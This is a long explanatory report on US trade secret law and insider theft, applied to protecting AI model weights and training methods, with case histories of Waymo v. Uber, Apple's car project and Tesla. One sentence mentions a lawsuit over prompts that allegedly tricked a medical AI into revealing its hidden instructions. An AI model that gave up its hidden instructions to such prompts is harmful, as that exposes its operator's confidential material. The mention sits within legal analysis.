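# What trade secret theft cases teach about protecting AI model weights from insiders

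## What does trade secret law protect, and what must AI developers keep secret?

A trade secret is information that has value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Recipes, customer lists, circuit layouts and source code can all be trade secrets. No government office examines or registers trade secrets, so the owner usually has to prove that one exists when accusing someone of taking it. The accused is often an insider to whom the owner had given access.

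Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have a lot to lose from insider theft. Their most valuable secrets include their training methods and their models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Self-driving car and chip companies have been losing designs to departing engineers for much longer, and the same law applies to thefts from AI developers.

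### The legal definition

US trade secret law comes mainly from court decisions, the states' versions of a model statute called the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, according to the *Overview of National and Regional Trade Secret System* (2024) from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The 2016 Act lets owners sue in federal court but does not replace the state laws, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Trade Secrets Law in the United States* points out. An older federal law, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, sets out the criminal offences. Other countries have their own statutes, but a treaty sets a minimum standard. Every World Trade Organization member must protect information that is secret, valuable because it is secret, and subject to reasonable safeguards, according to *Trade Secret Policy*,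 an archived US government page.

The same definition of a trade secret, found in the U.S. Code's *Protection of Trade Secrets* (2022), applies in federal civil suits and prosecutions. It covers all types of business, scientific, technical and engineering information, in any medium, as long as the information draws economic value from its secrecy and the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

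A trade secret must be valuable because certain people don't know it, and the law changed in 2016 as to which people count. The earlier test was whether "the public" knew the information or could readily find it out. This left unclear whether something counted as secret if the whole industry knew it and only laypeople did not, a question that the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) calls "perplexing". The current wording refers instead to people who could profit from the information, so a technique that every chip engineer knows is not a secret, even if no one else knows it.

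A trade secret can consist entirely of public elements if someone has combined them in a novel way, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for the western states, including California. This matters for AI because a training recipe may consist largely of published techniques, and its value may lie in their selection, order and settings.

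What counts as reasonable measures varies with the circumstances. The Congressional Research Service lists limiting access and telling employees that the information is confidential as the ordinary ones. The standard falls well short of perfection. Under *United States v. Liew*, a 2017 decision that the Ninth Circuit cites, prosecutors need not prove that the secret never got out.

Trade secrecy is difficult for AI companies because they sell the public access to the systems they want to keep secret. Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a law scholar's blog post, reports that courts give considerable weight to passwords, other cybersecurity measures and terms of use. Information that anyone can extract with a simple prompt has a much weaker claim to protection. The software company OpenEvidence has tested this by suing a rival, Pathway, over prompts that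 allegedly tricked OpenEvidence's medical AI system into revealing its hidden instructions. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, discusses that dispute in light of how courts tend to protect hidden architecture far more than features a user can see. Collings (2026), in *AI Practices To Protect Trade Secrets Amid Unstable Case Law*, warns that staff who type proprietary information into public AI tools may undermine the owner's argument that it guarded that information.

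The owner of a trade secret must show misappropriation to have a claim, so someone who learned the secret fairly is not liable for learning it. Misappropriation means acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret by improper means or in breach of a duty. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaching a duty of secrecy or persuading somebody else to breach one. An engineer may open a design file as part of the job, but does wrong by copying it without authorisation, or by later using or disclosing it in breach of the duty that came with access. A new employer can also be liable if it uses the information and knew, or had reason to know, that it came from someone who owed such a duty.

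Trade secret law allows a rival to buy a product and take it apart (reverse engineering) or to reach the same idea through its own research (independent derivation). A patent may protect an inventor even against independent discovery, and it removes the need for secrecy, according to the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Trade secrets*. However, a patent requires publication, which can happen within 18 months. Written Description judges that the usual considerations favour secrecy for AI algorithms, code, training data and weights, because keeping them secret is easy, patent eligibility is uncertain, and a patent holder would struggle to detect a competitor using a patented method inside its own data centre.

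Information also stops being a trade secret once it becomes generally known, whether its owner or a thief published it. The thief may still owe damages, but the owner cannot restore the secrecy. Court orders against using the information generally last only while it stays secret, according to WIPO, although a judge may extend one to cancel the head start gained through misappropriation.

### Skill, memory and the right to change jobs

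The law does not treat a departing engineer's experience as the employer's property. Under the Ninth Circuit instruction, the "personal skills, talents, or abilities" that an employee develops at work are not trade secrets. But an employee who leaves with specific facts in memory, such as a formula or a set of chip tolerances, may be taking a trade secret even if they take no documents.

So trade secret law protects particular information, not general ability. In principle, it doesn't matter whether someone took the information on a USB stick or in their head, but in practice it matters a lot. The US Justice Department has argued that memorising a secret and then exploiting it can be a crime. But in guidance quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it also concedes that tangible evidence of copying helps prosecutors answer the defence that "great minds think alike". Where such evidence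 is missing, the department suggests that a company may do better to sue first and make another criminal referral if more evidence turns up.

No definition cleanly separates a researcher's general skill from an employer's trade secrets. Suppose a researcher has spent two years learning which approaches to training fail. Some of that knowledge is judgement, which the researcher may take to any employer, but some may be the current employer's experimental results. If a colleague at the researcher's next job asks whether to try an approach, the answer could draw on both, and neither person might be able to tell them apart.

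The Defend Trade Secrets Act tends to favour employees' freedom to change jobs. A court may not use it to prevent a person from taking a job. The court may attach conditions to the job, but only on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". Its order also may not conflict with state laws that protect the freedom to practise a trade. California's laws are the most important of these for AI companies.

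### What the owner can win

The remedy owners often want most is an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Under the U.S. Code, a judge may forbid the use of a secret or order steps to protect it. In exceptional cases where a ban would be unfair, the judge may let the use continue in return for a royalty.

The owner can also recover its actual losses, plus any gains by the other side that those losses do not already reflect. A court can award a reasonable royalty in place of both. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court may add exemplary damages to punish the defendant, up to twice the basic award. This can triple the total, for example from $10 million to $30 million, although people often call it "double damages". The winner may also recover legal fees. According to the National Law Review, one court used Virginia law to define "willfully and maliciously"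 as conscious disregard of another's rights, and found such disregard in how the defendant had stolen source code.

In extraordinary circumstances, the Act also lets a judge order federal officers to seize property before the accused has heard of the case. The applicant must show, among other things, that the accused actually possesses the secret and would evade an ordinary order. A hearing must follow within seven days. This could be the most useful tool in the statute when a stolen file is on a laptop or drive, but only if the owner finds out while there is still only one copy to seize.

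Owners have three years to sue from when they discovered the misappropriation, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. They bear the burden of proof throughout.

### The two federal crimes

Prosecutors can charge an individual with theft of trade secrets, economic espionage, or both. The two offences cover much the same acts, including unauthorised copying, downloading and transmission. The main difference is whom the thief means to benefit. Under both, attempts carry the same penalties as completed thefts.

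| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Intended benefit | An economic benefit to anyone other than the owner | A benefit of any kind to a foreign government, or to a body or agent tied to one; knowing that it will follow is enough |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend it or know of it | Not required |
| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine for an individual | $250,000, or twice the gain or loss if that is more | $5 million, or twice the gain or loss if that is more |
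| Maximum fine for an organisation under the statute | $5 million, or three times the secret's value if that is more | $10 million, or three times the secret's value if that is more |

A foreign company counts as a foreign government only if the government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or similarly dominates it. That makes espionage hard to prove, as the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, showed. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft for taking confidential files about Google's AI supercomputers. The evidence included Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and plans to assist two entities that the Chinese government controls, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*.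 The trial judge nonetheless threw out all seven espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that the conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

The theft counts stood. Ding's lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reported. But the theft offence requires none of those things. Copying with the required intent is enough, even if the intended profit never comes.

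The maximum terms are a poor guide to actual sentences. Ding faced up to ten years on each remaining count but received a year less a day and was ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding has appealed against the conviction.

The Congressional Research Service notes that a person who takes a trade secret does not commit the theft offence unless they intend it to benefit someone economically. An employee who, on principle, posted a model's weights online might try that defence. Prosecutors could reply that free weights benefit whoever downloads them, and it is hard to say who would win. The owner could still sue, because civil liability does not require a profit motive.

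### Weights and training methods

Almost any information inside an AI company can be a trade secret if it is valuable and the company guards it. The legal category is much broader than algorithms and weights, according to an article in Lawfare. Algorithms and weights are worth treating separately from each other because they leave a company in very different ways.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in a large file or set of files, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. Training methods are the techniques and know-how that developers use to build and improve models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, calls them algorithmic insights. The term covers a model's architecture, ways of cleaning data, techniques for refining a model after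 its main training, and ways to run it more efficiently.

A thief can run or adapt stolen weights immediately, without doing any further research. A stolen method can improve many future models, but using it takes computing power, data and engineering talent. A thief who lacks these could sell the method to someone who has them. The RAND researchers give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. A rival who had obtained that technique before its publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have improved every language model it went on to train. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods together halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

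Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but a method is usually spread across source code, documents, chat messages and the memories of the people who worked on it. Some methods fill tens of thousands of lines of code, while others can be explained in a few sentences. Experts at a RAND workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. RAND has therefore created separate scales of security levels for weights and for methods. The two still overlap, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

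Trade secret law fits model weights rather well. Written Description says only that weights "potentially" qualify, but AI companies treat them as secrets, and the legal elements seem easy to meet, at least for a developer that has not released them. Nobody can memorise the file, so a thief has to take a copy, which gives prosecutors the tangible evidence they like to have. Two developers who train their models separately will not end up with the same numbers, so a person caught with a copy can hardly claim independent discovery. However, the law cannot make weights secret again once they have been published.

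Nearly every limit in trade secret law favours the person who leaves when the secret is a training method. Rivals work on the same problems and may find the same methods independently. Outsiders can infer some methods by watching how a model behaves. Much of the rest is hard to separate from a researcher's general skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some methods give an advantage for only a few weeks, and a lawsuit would take longer than that.

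### Who counts as an insider

An insider is someone with authorised access who takes or passes on what that access reveals. Insiders can be contractors, suppliers and partners as well as employees. Many people may know about a training method, including the researchers who devised it, the engineers who put it into code, the IT staff who run the systems, and perhaps an executive who saw it in a presentation.

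Some insiders reveal secrets without meaning harm. The RAND study counts staff who accidentally disclose something in conversation or in a conference talk among the major risks. Criminal law mostly doesn't cover these people because both offences require a knowing act, even though the developer's loss is the same.

Trade secret law gives immunity from civil and criminal liability to an employee, contractor or consultant who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must give notice of this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that doesn't cannot collect exemplary damages or legal fees from an employee who did not receive the notice, even if that employee stole trade secrets.

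## What happened in Waymo's case against Uber?

In December 2015 Anthony Levandowski, a founding member of Google's self-driving car project, copied about 14,000 of the project's files. He resigned less than seven weeks later. The following summer Uber bought his new company, Otto, and put him in charge of its self-driving cars. Google's project had become a separate company, Waymo, by the time it sued Uber in February 2017. The lawsuit and the later prosecution made public emails, deal terms and a confidential forensic report, so outsiders can follow this theft more closely than most.

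The dispute centred on lidar, a sensor that builds a three-dimensional picture of nearby objects by bouncing laser beams off them. Companies could buy lidar off the shelf, but Google and Uber both wanted their own designs. Levandowski ran the team that produced Google's.

### The download

Levandowski had outside interests in lidar long before he took the files. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Indictment* (2019) alleged that in 2012 he helped form a lidar company, later named Tyto, without telling Google. By 2015 Tyto was trying to sell its technology to self-driving companies, including Uber. Levandowski's own talks with Uber began around May of that year. Uber's executives first considered becoming a customer of the company he planned to start, but by autumn they were discussing buying it.

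Google kept its circuit board designs on a server known as SVN. Engineers had to email an administrator for a username and password, and could connect only through special software. William Alsup (2017), the judge in the civil case, wrote in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al* that Google also encrypted the server's traffic and regularly audited its list of authorised users. These controls could keep out strangers, but Levandowski was a senior insider who got his credentials by requesting them.

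As a manager he had little reason to use the server. According to the federal prosecutors Anderson, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *United States' Sentencing Memorandum*, he opened it only once, on 11 December 2015, and downloaded the entire repository. The files totaled 9.7 gigabytes, including 2 gigabytes from lidar folders. On 14 December he moved them to his personal laptop. Four days later he wiped his work laptop by installing a new operating system.

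Prosecutors showed that Levandowski's downloads fell close to his negotiations with Uber. On 20 December he met Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, about the acquisition. The next day he uploaded Google lidar files to his personal Dropbox account. On 4 January 2016 he downloaded about five more files and met Uber executives, with whom he discussed tying payouts to milestones. The two sides negotiated payments for progress on lidar from 9 to 12 January. During those talks, on 11 January, he downloaded the "Chauffeur Weekly Update", named after Google's codename for the project. This 61-page spreadsheet listed the team's quarterly goals and the technical problems its engineers had solved, which would have been useful to anyone about to promise a working lidar by a certain date.

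Levandowski told investigators that he had stored Google files on his own devices in the normal course of work, and that colleagues commonly shared files through Dropbox. That may well explain some of the older material he still had, but it does much less to explain why he downloaded the contents of a server he had never used before, at the height of his talks with a competitor. On 5 January he had told a colleague, Pierre-Yves Droz, that he planned to "replicate" Google's lidar at his new company.

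He formed that company, Ottomotto (Otto for short), on 15 January and resigned on 27 January without notice. By then he had held recruitment meetings at his home, which Google employees attended. Within two months Otto had about 30 employees, and by his own count 16 of them had come from Google.

### The forensic check and the indemnity

Two days after Levandowski resigned, Uber was already discussing in internal emails "due diligence" on Otto in anticipation of litigation.

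On 22 February Uber and Otto signed a term sheet, an outline of the deal. It had a category of "Bad Acts", which included misappropriating the former employer's trade secrets and breaking a promise not to solicit its staff. Before signing anything binding, Uber and Otto had to hire a forensic firm, Stroz Friedberg, to look for such acts by certain Otto employees. Once Uber signed a binding agreement, it would have to indemnify those employees, bearing the cost of any claims by Google over Bad Acts, even if the purchase later fell through. These terms became public when Waymo demanded to see the forensic report and a magistrate judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley (2017), ruled on the request in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al*.

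The indemnity covered a theft committed before the signing only if the employee had truthfully disclosed it to Stroz Friedberg. Uber could also go to court or arbitration afterwards to recover its money from an employee who had withheld information.

This gave Otto's engineers a good reason to confess, but it did not let Uber back out if they did. The binding contract, dated 11 April 2016, required Uber to go through with the purchase even if someone had committed a Bad Act beforehand. Uber therefore had to decide whether to walk away before it signed, when Stroz Friedberg was still months from finishing its work. On the same date, Uber, Otto, Levandowski and his co-founder Lior Ron agreed in writing to defend themselves jointly against litigation over the deal.

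Uber did have some information from the investigation before it signed. In early April, its outside lawyers asked for the interim findings and received redacted interview notes, data about the employees' devices and an oral briefing. Uber's general counsel, Salle Yoo, was on a call about the investigation the day before the signing. She did not see the report itself until May 2017, according to Corporate Counsel (2018).

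For its final report, *Summary Report Project Unicorn Investigation* (5 August 2016), Stroz Friedberg collected 53 devices and online accounts from five Otto employees. On Levandowski's laptop, the investigators found about 50,000 Google work emails and many confidential files about the car project, some of which he had opened after leaving Google. He had seemed surprised to find so much there, but the investigators found it hard to believe that he had not known.

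Levandowski also told them about five disks of Google source code, design files and laser files that he had found in a closet at home. He had told Uber about the disks on 11 March 2016. By his account, one Uber executive told him to preserve them, while Kalanick wanted nothing to do with them and told him to "do what he needed to do". Ron recalled that Kalanick did not care what happened to the disks as long as the data never reached Uber.

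Levandowski said that he then took the disks to a shredding company in Oakland, watched the machine destroy them, paid cash and got no receipt. When the investigators checked, no one at the company recognised his photograph, and its manager could not find a receipt with his signature. She found one for five disks, paid in cash three days after the meeting, with an illegible signature. Levandowski may have had the disks shredded and been wrong about the day, but no one has proved it.

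The laptop's records also showed that about 24,000 files and folders in a directory named "chauffeur-svn" were moved to the trash on 14 December 2015, the same day that, according to prosecutors, he copied the SVN files to that laptop. In March 2016 he texted someone about a reminder to "delete the iMessages every night". Ron's computer had searches for how to delete files securely. Stroz Friedberg acknowledged that many of these deletions could have been good-faith attempts to get rid of material the men had no right to keep, but criticised them for continuing to delete when they knew a forensic examination was coming.

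Stroz Friedberg found no evidence that Levandowski had passed Google data to Otto or anyone else, which was the finding that helped Uber most. It is weaker than it sounds because the investigators did not read every relevant document, could not tell whether the 734 source code files on his devices belonged to Google, and never got to examine the five disks.

Uber completed the purchase that month for about $680 million. Its executives had known since March that Levandowski had kept Google files. Google did not discover the downloads until October.

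### How Waymo found out

Google found the downloads about two months before a supplier's misdirected email arrived, but in the well-known version of the story, the email exposed the theft. Waymo encouraged that impression when it announced its lawsuit. *A note on our lawsuit against Otto and Uber* (2017) describes the unexpected email first and the downloads second.

In the summer of 2016, Google grew suspicious about how many people were leaving to join Levandowski. Fifteen engineers eventually left its self-driving project for Otto, according to Korosec (2017). Google investigated the departures, and around October forensics engineer Gary Brown discovered Levandowski's mass download and smaller exports by two colleagues who had followed him. One of the two, Sameer Kshirsagar, later swore that he had exported his five documents for his job at Google and had taken no copies with him.

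At that point Google could show that Levandowski had copied its files but not that Uber was using them. On 13 December, a Waymo employee was unexpectedly included in an email thread among staff at Gorilla Circuits, which made lidar components for Waymo. The thread had the subject line "OTTO FILES" and included drawings of a circuit board for Uber that, Waymo said, closely resembled its own latest design. Waymo then made a public records request in Nevada, where Otto had tested vehicles. On 9 February 2017 it obtained a document in which Otto told state officials that it had a custom-built lidar with 64 lasers. Waymo sued two weeks later.

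Copying files by improper means is already misappropriation, so Waymo could have acted against Levandowski in October. Acting against Uber was harder because Waymo had to connect the company to the secrets. Uber later complained that Waymo had waited too long. Alsup rejected this complaint because Uber was also arguing that Waymo still had no evidence of use. He thought it was reasonable for Waymo to wait until it had some.

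Luck affected when Waymo sued Uber more than whether Levandowski was caught, since a deliberate search caught him, though ten months late. Without the email, Waymo might still have found the Nevada document, or it might have had to wait until Uber's lidar was on the road and could be inspected. By then, Uber's engineers would have built a great deal on whatever Waymo technology they had used.

The lucky clue was also partly misleading. Waymo's expert witness predicted from the drawings and the Nevada document that Uber's lidar sent and received its beams through a single lens, which would have infringed two Waymo patents. The lidar did not work that way, and Alsup called the expert "flat-out wrong" and found the patent claims too weak to justify any relief.

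### The order against Levandowski

In March 2017 Waymo asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would last until trial. Levandowski refused to answer nearly all questions, relying on his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, and Uber withheld the forensic report as legally privileged. Waymo asked the judge to treat these refusals as evidence against Uber. He declined, partly because he had warned Waymo that a quick hearing would mean arguing with incomplete evidence, and Waymo had insisted on one anyway.

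Alsup ordered Uber on 11 May to take Levandowski off all lidar work, stop him from discussing lidar with anyone at the company, and use its full authority as an employer to get the files back by the end of the month. Uber also had to account under oath for every person who had seen or heard any part of the files, and to log every conversation in which Levandowski had mentioned lidar. A court-appointed official would monitor compliance. Waymo had to post a $5 million bond before the order took effect.

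The order was narrow. Uber had voluntarily taken Levandowski off lidar work shortly before, and Alsup let the company keep developing its technology, including the features he suspected came from Waymo. He partly blamed Waymo for the order's limits, because it had claimed 121 trade secrets and kept changing their definitions. He dismissed one of them, about how to arrange lasers behind a lens, as "Optics 101". He thought Waymo was trying to use its particular solutions to claim ownership of general engineering principles.

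Alsup had good reason to restrain the engineer, Levandowski, instead of the product. Levandowski could read the files at home without putting them on an Uber server, and such misuse might be "virtually untraceable". If he then had a breakthrough, Uber could attribute it to his brilliance. An AI developer that suspected a rival of using its training methods would find the misuse even harder to trace, because Waymo at least had a circuit board to compare with its own.

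On the same day, Alsup sent the case to federal prosecutors in a one-paragraph *Order of Referral to United States Attorney* (2017), taking no position on whether they should bring charges. Uber fired Levandowski in a letter dated 26 May. In June, Corley ordered Uber to give Waymo the forensic report, including what Levandowski had told the investigators about his past acts. The deal had rewarded him for telling them. Levandowski had claimed that his privilege with his own lawyer covered the report, but Uber and Otto had hired the investigators, Stroz Friedberg, and no lawyer had attended his interviews.

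### Did Uber use the files?

No court ever decided whether Uber used the files taken from Waymo. The best evidence that it did comes from two features of Fuji, the lidar Uber was developing in 2017. One concerned the placement of laser diodes on circuit boards, and the other a particular configuration of boards and diodes. The public version of Judge Alsup's order blacks out the details, but both features matched Waymo's design, and Uber could not point to any technical literature that disclosed either one. Asked about the first, an Uber engineer testified that the choice had not mattered much even in Waymo's design and was just "easy to type". Alsup did not find this credible. He concluded that at least some information from the files had "seeped" into Uber's work.

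But Alsup reached that conclusion early in the case, on a limited record. Waymo only had to raise "serious questions" about the merits, which is much easier than proving its case to a jury. He also noted that further discovery might still disprove Waymo's claim about the diodes.

Uber always denied using the files. It said that it had developed its lidar independently and that searches of its servers had found none of the 14,000 files. When the forensic report became public in October 2017, Uber added that Waymo had spent 60 hours inspecting its facilities, source code, documents and computers without finding any Google material, according to BuzzFeed News' *Uber's Internal Investigation Into Allegedly Stolen Trade Secrets Was Just Made Public*. This is some evidence for Uber's denial, because if its engineers had been working from the stolen designs on a large scale, copies or extracts would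 probably have turned up.

The absence of the files from Uber's computers does not settle whether Levandowski used them, because he did not need to put them there to do so. Uber's account of how it developed its lidar also left him out almost entirely. Alsup found that hard to believe, given how much the company had paid to hire him.

In the criminal case, Levandowski admitted that he had opened the Weekly Update after resigning. Records from his laptop show that he last did so on 24 February 2016, two days after Uber and Otto signed the term sheet. The prosecutors thought it plausible that he was using it to solve problems at Otto, but they offered no direct evidence of that, and Levandowski objected that much of their wider account had not been tested by cross-examination. There is overwhelming evidence that he took the files, but only suggestive evidence that they shaped Uber's lidar.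 The latter rests mainly on two design features, and the question never reached a verdict.

### Settlement, sentence and pardon

Waymo and Uber settled in February 2018, during the jury trial. Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, received Uber shares worth $245 million and dropped the remaining trade secret claims, according to Gizmodo.

Google had meanwhile pursued Levandowski in private arbitration over the engineers he had recruited. It won $179 million, Techyes reported, and he declared bankruptcy because he could not pay. He also sued Uber in July 2020 for money he said it owed him under its agreement to buy Otto.

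Federal prosecutors indicted Levandowski in August 2019 on 33 counts of theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, one for each file. They expected to fight over whether each file really was a trade secret, with experts on both sides. That fight never took place, because in March 2020 Levandowski agreed to plead guilty to the last count, which concerned a spreadsheet called the Weekly Update. He admitted that the spreadsheet was a trade secret and that he had downloaded it intending to benefit himself and Uber, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Signs Agreement To Plead Guilty*. The prosecutors dropped the other 32 counts, including all 26 that concerned the SVN server, so he was never convicted of stealing the circuit board designs that had started the affair.

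The plea agreement put the loss at up to $1.5 million, and that figure largely determined the recommended sentence. Under the federal guidelines, this kind of theft starts at offense level 6. A loss between $550,000 and $1.5 million adds 14 levels, and accepting responsibility subtracts three. For someone with no criminal record, level 17 means 24 to 30 months in prison. The prosecutors asked for 27 months. Levandowski's lawyers proposed a year of home confinement, a $95,000 fine and 12 speeches to aspiring engineers about his crime, according to Courthouse News.

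On 4 August 2020 Alsup, who also presided over the criminal case, sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison. He called the theft "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. He also called Levandowski a brilliant engineer of a kind the country needed. But he thought a sentence without prison would give "a green light" to every future brilliant engineer tempted to steal, according to The Ghana Report's *He gets 18 months in prison for stealing Google files*.

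Alsup let Levandowski stay out of prison until the COVID-19 pandemic had eased, and Levandowski never served his sentence. President Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021, the last event in the case timeline in Law360's *USA v. Levandowski*.

| Date | Event | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2015 | Levandowski downloads about 14,000 files | |
| 27 January 2016 | He resigns from Google | |
| 22 February 2016 | Uber and Otto sign the term sheet | |
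| 11 April 2016 | Date of the binding purchase agreement | |
| August 2016 | Uber completes the purchase of Otto | About $680 million |
| Around October 2016 | Google discovers the downloads | |
| 13 December 2016 | A supplier's email reaches Waymo by mistake | |
| 23 February 2017 | Waymo sues Uber and Otto | |
| 11 May 2017 | Alsup bars Levandowski from Uber's lidar work | $5 million bond from Waymo |
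| 26 May 2017 | Date of Uber's letter firing Levandowski | |
| February 2018 | Waymo and Uber settle | $245 million in Uber shares |
| August 2019 | Grand jury indicts Levandowski on 33 counts | |
| March 2020 | He agrees to plead guilty to one count | Admitted loss of up to $1.5 million |
| By August 2020 | Arbitration award against Levandowski | $179 million |
| 4 August 2020 | Sentence of 18 months in prison | $95,000 fine and $756,499.22 in restitution |
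| January 2021 | Presidential pardon | |

### What each side gained and lost

Waymo did better than the others, though by less than one would expect from the sums involved. It got the shares, and its lawsuit got Levandowski out of Uber within about three months. But Levandowski could not pay the $179 million award against him, and the restitution covered only what Waymo and Google had spent helping the criminal investigation. Prosecutors said he never returned the files, and nobody has established what happened to every copy.

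Uber paid heavily for an executive who stayed nine months. DW reported that Waymo's complaint accused Uber of using stolen technology to revive a stalled programme. If Uber intended this, it had little success, since Gizmodo reported after the indictment that its self-driving effort still lagged behind those of Waymo and Lyft. The forensic check also protected Uber less than it might have hoped. It gave Uber an early warning, which Uber did not act on, and it gave Alsup another reason to think that Uber knew or should have known what it was buying.

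Levandowski lost his job and his fortune, and for a few months he faced prison. Some of the engineers who had followed him suffered as well. According to prosecutors, a number of them had joined Otto to build a company from the ground up and did not know that he had meant to sell it to Uber all along.

Levandowski could probably have got most of what he wanted without stealing anything. Prosecutors pointed out that Chris Urmson and Jiajun Zhu had also left Google's project and now ran their own self-driving and robotics companies, without any trouble from Google or the police. Uber had been interested in Levandowski and his team months before he accessed the server. The defence told the court that he was "not someone who has to steal anything" because he already knew the technology, which may well have been true but was a poor excuse for taking 14,000 files.

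## How else did self-driving car designs leave with engineers?

Unlike Levandowski, who had a company to sell, most others accused of taking self-driving car secrets were changing jobs or looking for new ones. They used everyday tools such as a spouse's laptop, a USB device or a personal cloud account. US prosecutors charged three engineers from Apple's car project. Tesla, its smaller competitor WeRide and the French parts supplier Valeo sued over similar departures.

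### Three engineers on Apple's car project

Apple kept its car project secret from most of its own staff. To learn about it, an employee needed a sponsor already on the project, a business reason and an administrator's approval. Apple called this process "disclosure". Most of those approved then had to apply separately to use the project's databases. Even so, by April 2018 about 5,000 of Apple's more than 135,000 employees had disclosure and about 2,700 could open at least one database, according to FBI agent Eric Proudfoot's *Criminal Complaint* (2018). These employees also attended secrecy training, which covered a ban on storing Apple's material on devices they did not control.

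Xiaolang Zhang designed and tested circuit boards for the project and had broad access to the databases. On Saturday 28 April 2018, at the end of his paternity leave, security cameras recorded him entering the project's labs at night and leaving within an hour with a large box. That weekend he generated 3,390 rows of activity in a database of technical documents, more than twice as many as in the nine months from July 2017 to March 2018. He resigned on Monday, saying he wanted to be near his sick mother in China, and then disclosed that he was going to work for XPeng, a Chinese electric car maker.

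Zhang's supervisor found him evasive and called in security, who cut off his access the same day. Two days later he told Apple's investigators that he had not been on campus during his leave, and changed his account when they said they knew otherwise. He admitted taking two circuit boards and a server, and sending project data to his wife's laptop by AirDrop, which passes files directly between nearby Apple devices. The laptop held a folder of about 40 gigabytes. Zhang said that he wanted to study the data and that the hardware might help him in another job at Apple. He later told the FBI that he copied the files because he had to hand in his work laptop and wanted to be able to open them afterwards.

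On 27 June FBI agents searched Zhang's home, and law enforcement officers searched the home of Weibao Wang, another engineer who had left the project that April. Neither search ended in an arrest. Wang told the officers that he had no travel plans, bought a one-way ticket to Guangzhou at 8:34 that evening and left on a flight just before midnight. Ten days later Zhang bought a last-minute ticket to China, and agents arrested him at San José airport after he had passed through security.

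Wang had worked on software for labelling real-world objects. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, he accepted a job with the US subsidiary of a Chinese self-driving company in November 2017, but did not resign from Apple until more than four months later and never told his supervisor where he was going. When Apple reviewed its access logs in May 2018, it found that he had opened large amounts of sensitive material in his last days there. Investigators later found the project's entire source code on devices from his home, and found that he had last opened most of the files named in the charges while working for his new employer. These details are allegations from a case in which a grand jury indicted him in April 2023, almost five years after he had left the country.

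The third engineer, Jizhong Chen, had been at Apple for about six months when a colleague saw him photographing the project's secure workspace with a wide-angle lens in January 2019, the South China Morning Post reported. Apple found around 100 photographs and more than 2,000 confidential files on his personal devices. Chen had backed up his whole work computer to his own hard drive, according to Digital Guardian's *Second Engineer Accused of Stealing Autonomous Car Trade Secrets from Apple*. CNN (2019) reported that, according to prosecutors, he had described the files to Apple as an "insurance policy" in case he lost his job. He had not told Apple that he had applied to a Chinese self-driving company. The FBI arrested him the day before he was due to fly to China, according to *Chinese engineer charged in theft of Apple car secrets* (2019).

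Only Zhang's case has a known sentence. He pleaded guilty in August 2022 to stealing one 25-page document of circuit board schematics and received 120 days in prison in February 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Trade Secrets Theft* (2024). NTD's *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2024) reported that Chen had pleaded not guilty and was still awaiting trial that month.

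### Tesla's suits

Guangzhi Cao worked on Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, for two years before joining XPeng's US unit, XMotors, in January 2019. In late 2018 he uploaded 300,000 files and directories, including Autopilot source code, to his personal iCloud account, according to Pandaily's *Tesla Settles Two-year IP Dispute with Former Engineer Cao Guangzhi*. Tesla sued him in 2019 but never sued XMotors. In an April 2021 settlement, Cao admitted copying the code, apologised and made a token payment, as Ren reported in the South China Morning Post.

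XMotors said that Tesla had produced no credible evidence that XMotors had ever possessed Tesla's information, let alone used it. InsideEVs' *Comparison Of Source Codes Proves Xpeng Didn't Use Tesla IP* goes further and argues that Tesla would certainly have sued XMotors if a forensic analysis had found Tesla's code in XMotors' system. The inference is reasonable because XMotors could have paid far more than Cao. But "proves" is too strong because, as in Uber's case, the absence of copied files does not rule out use.

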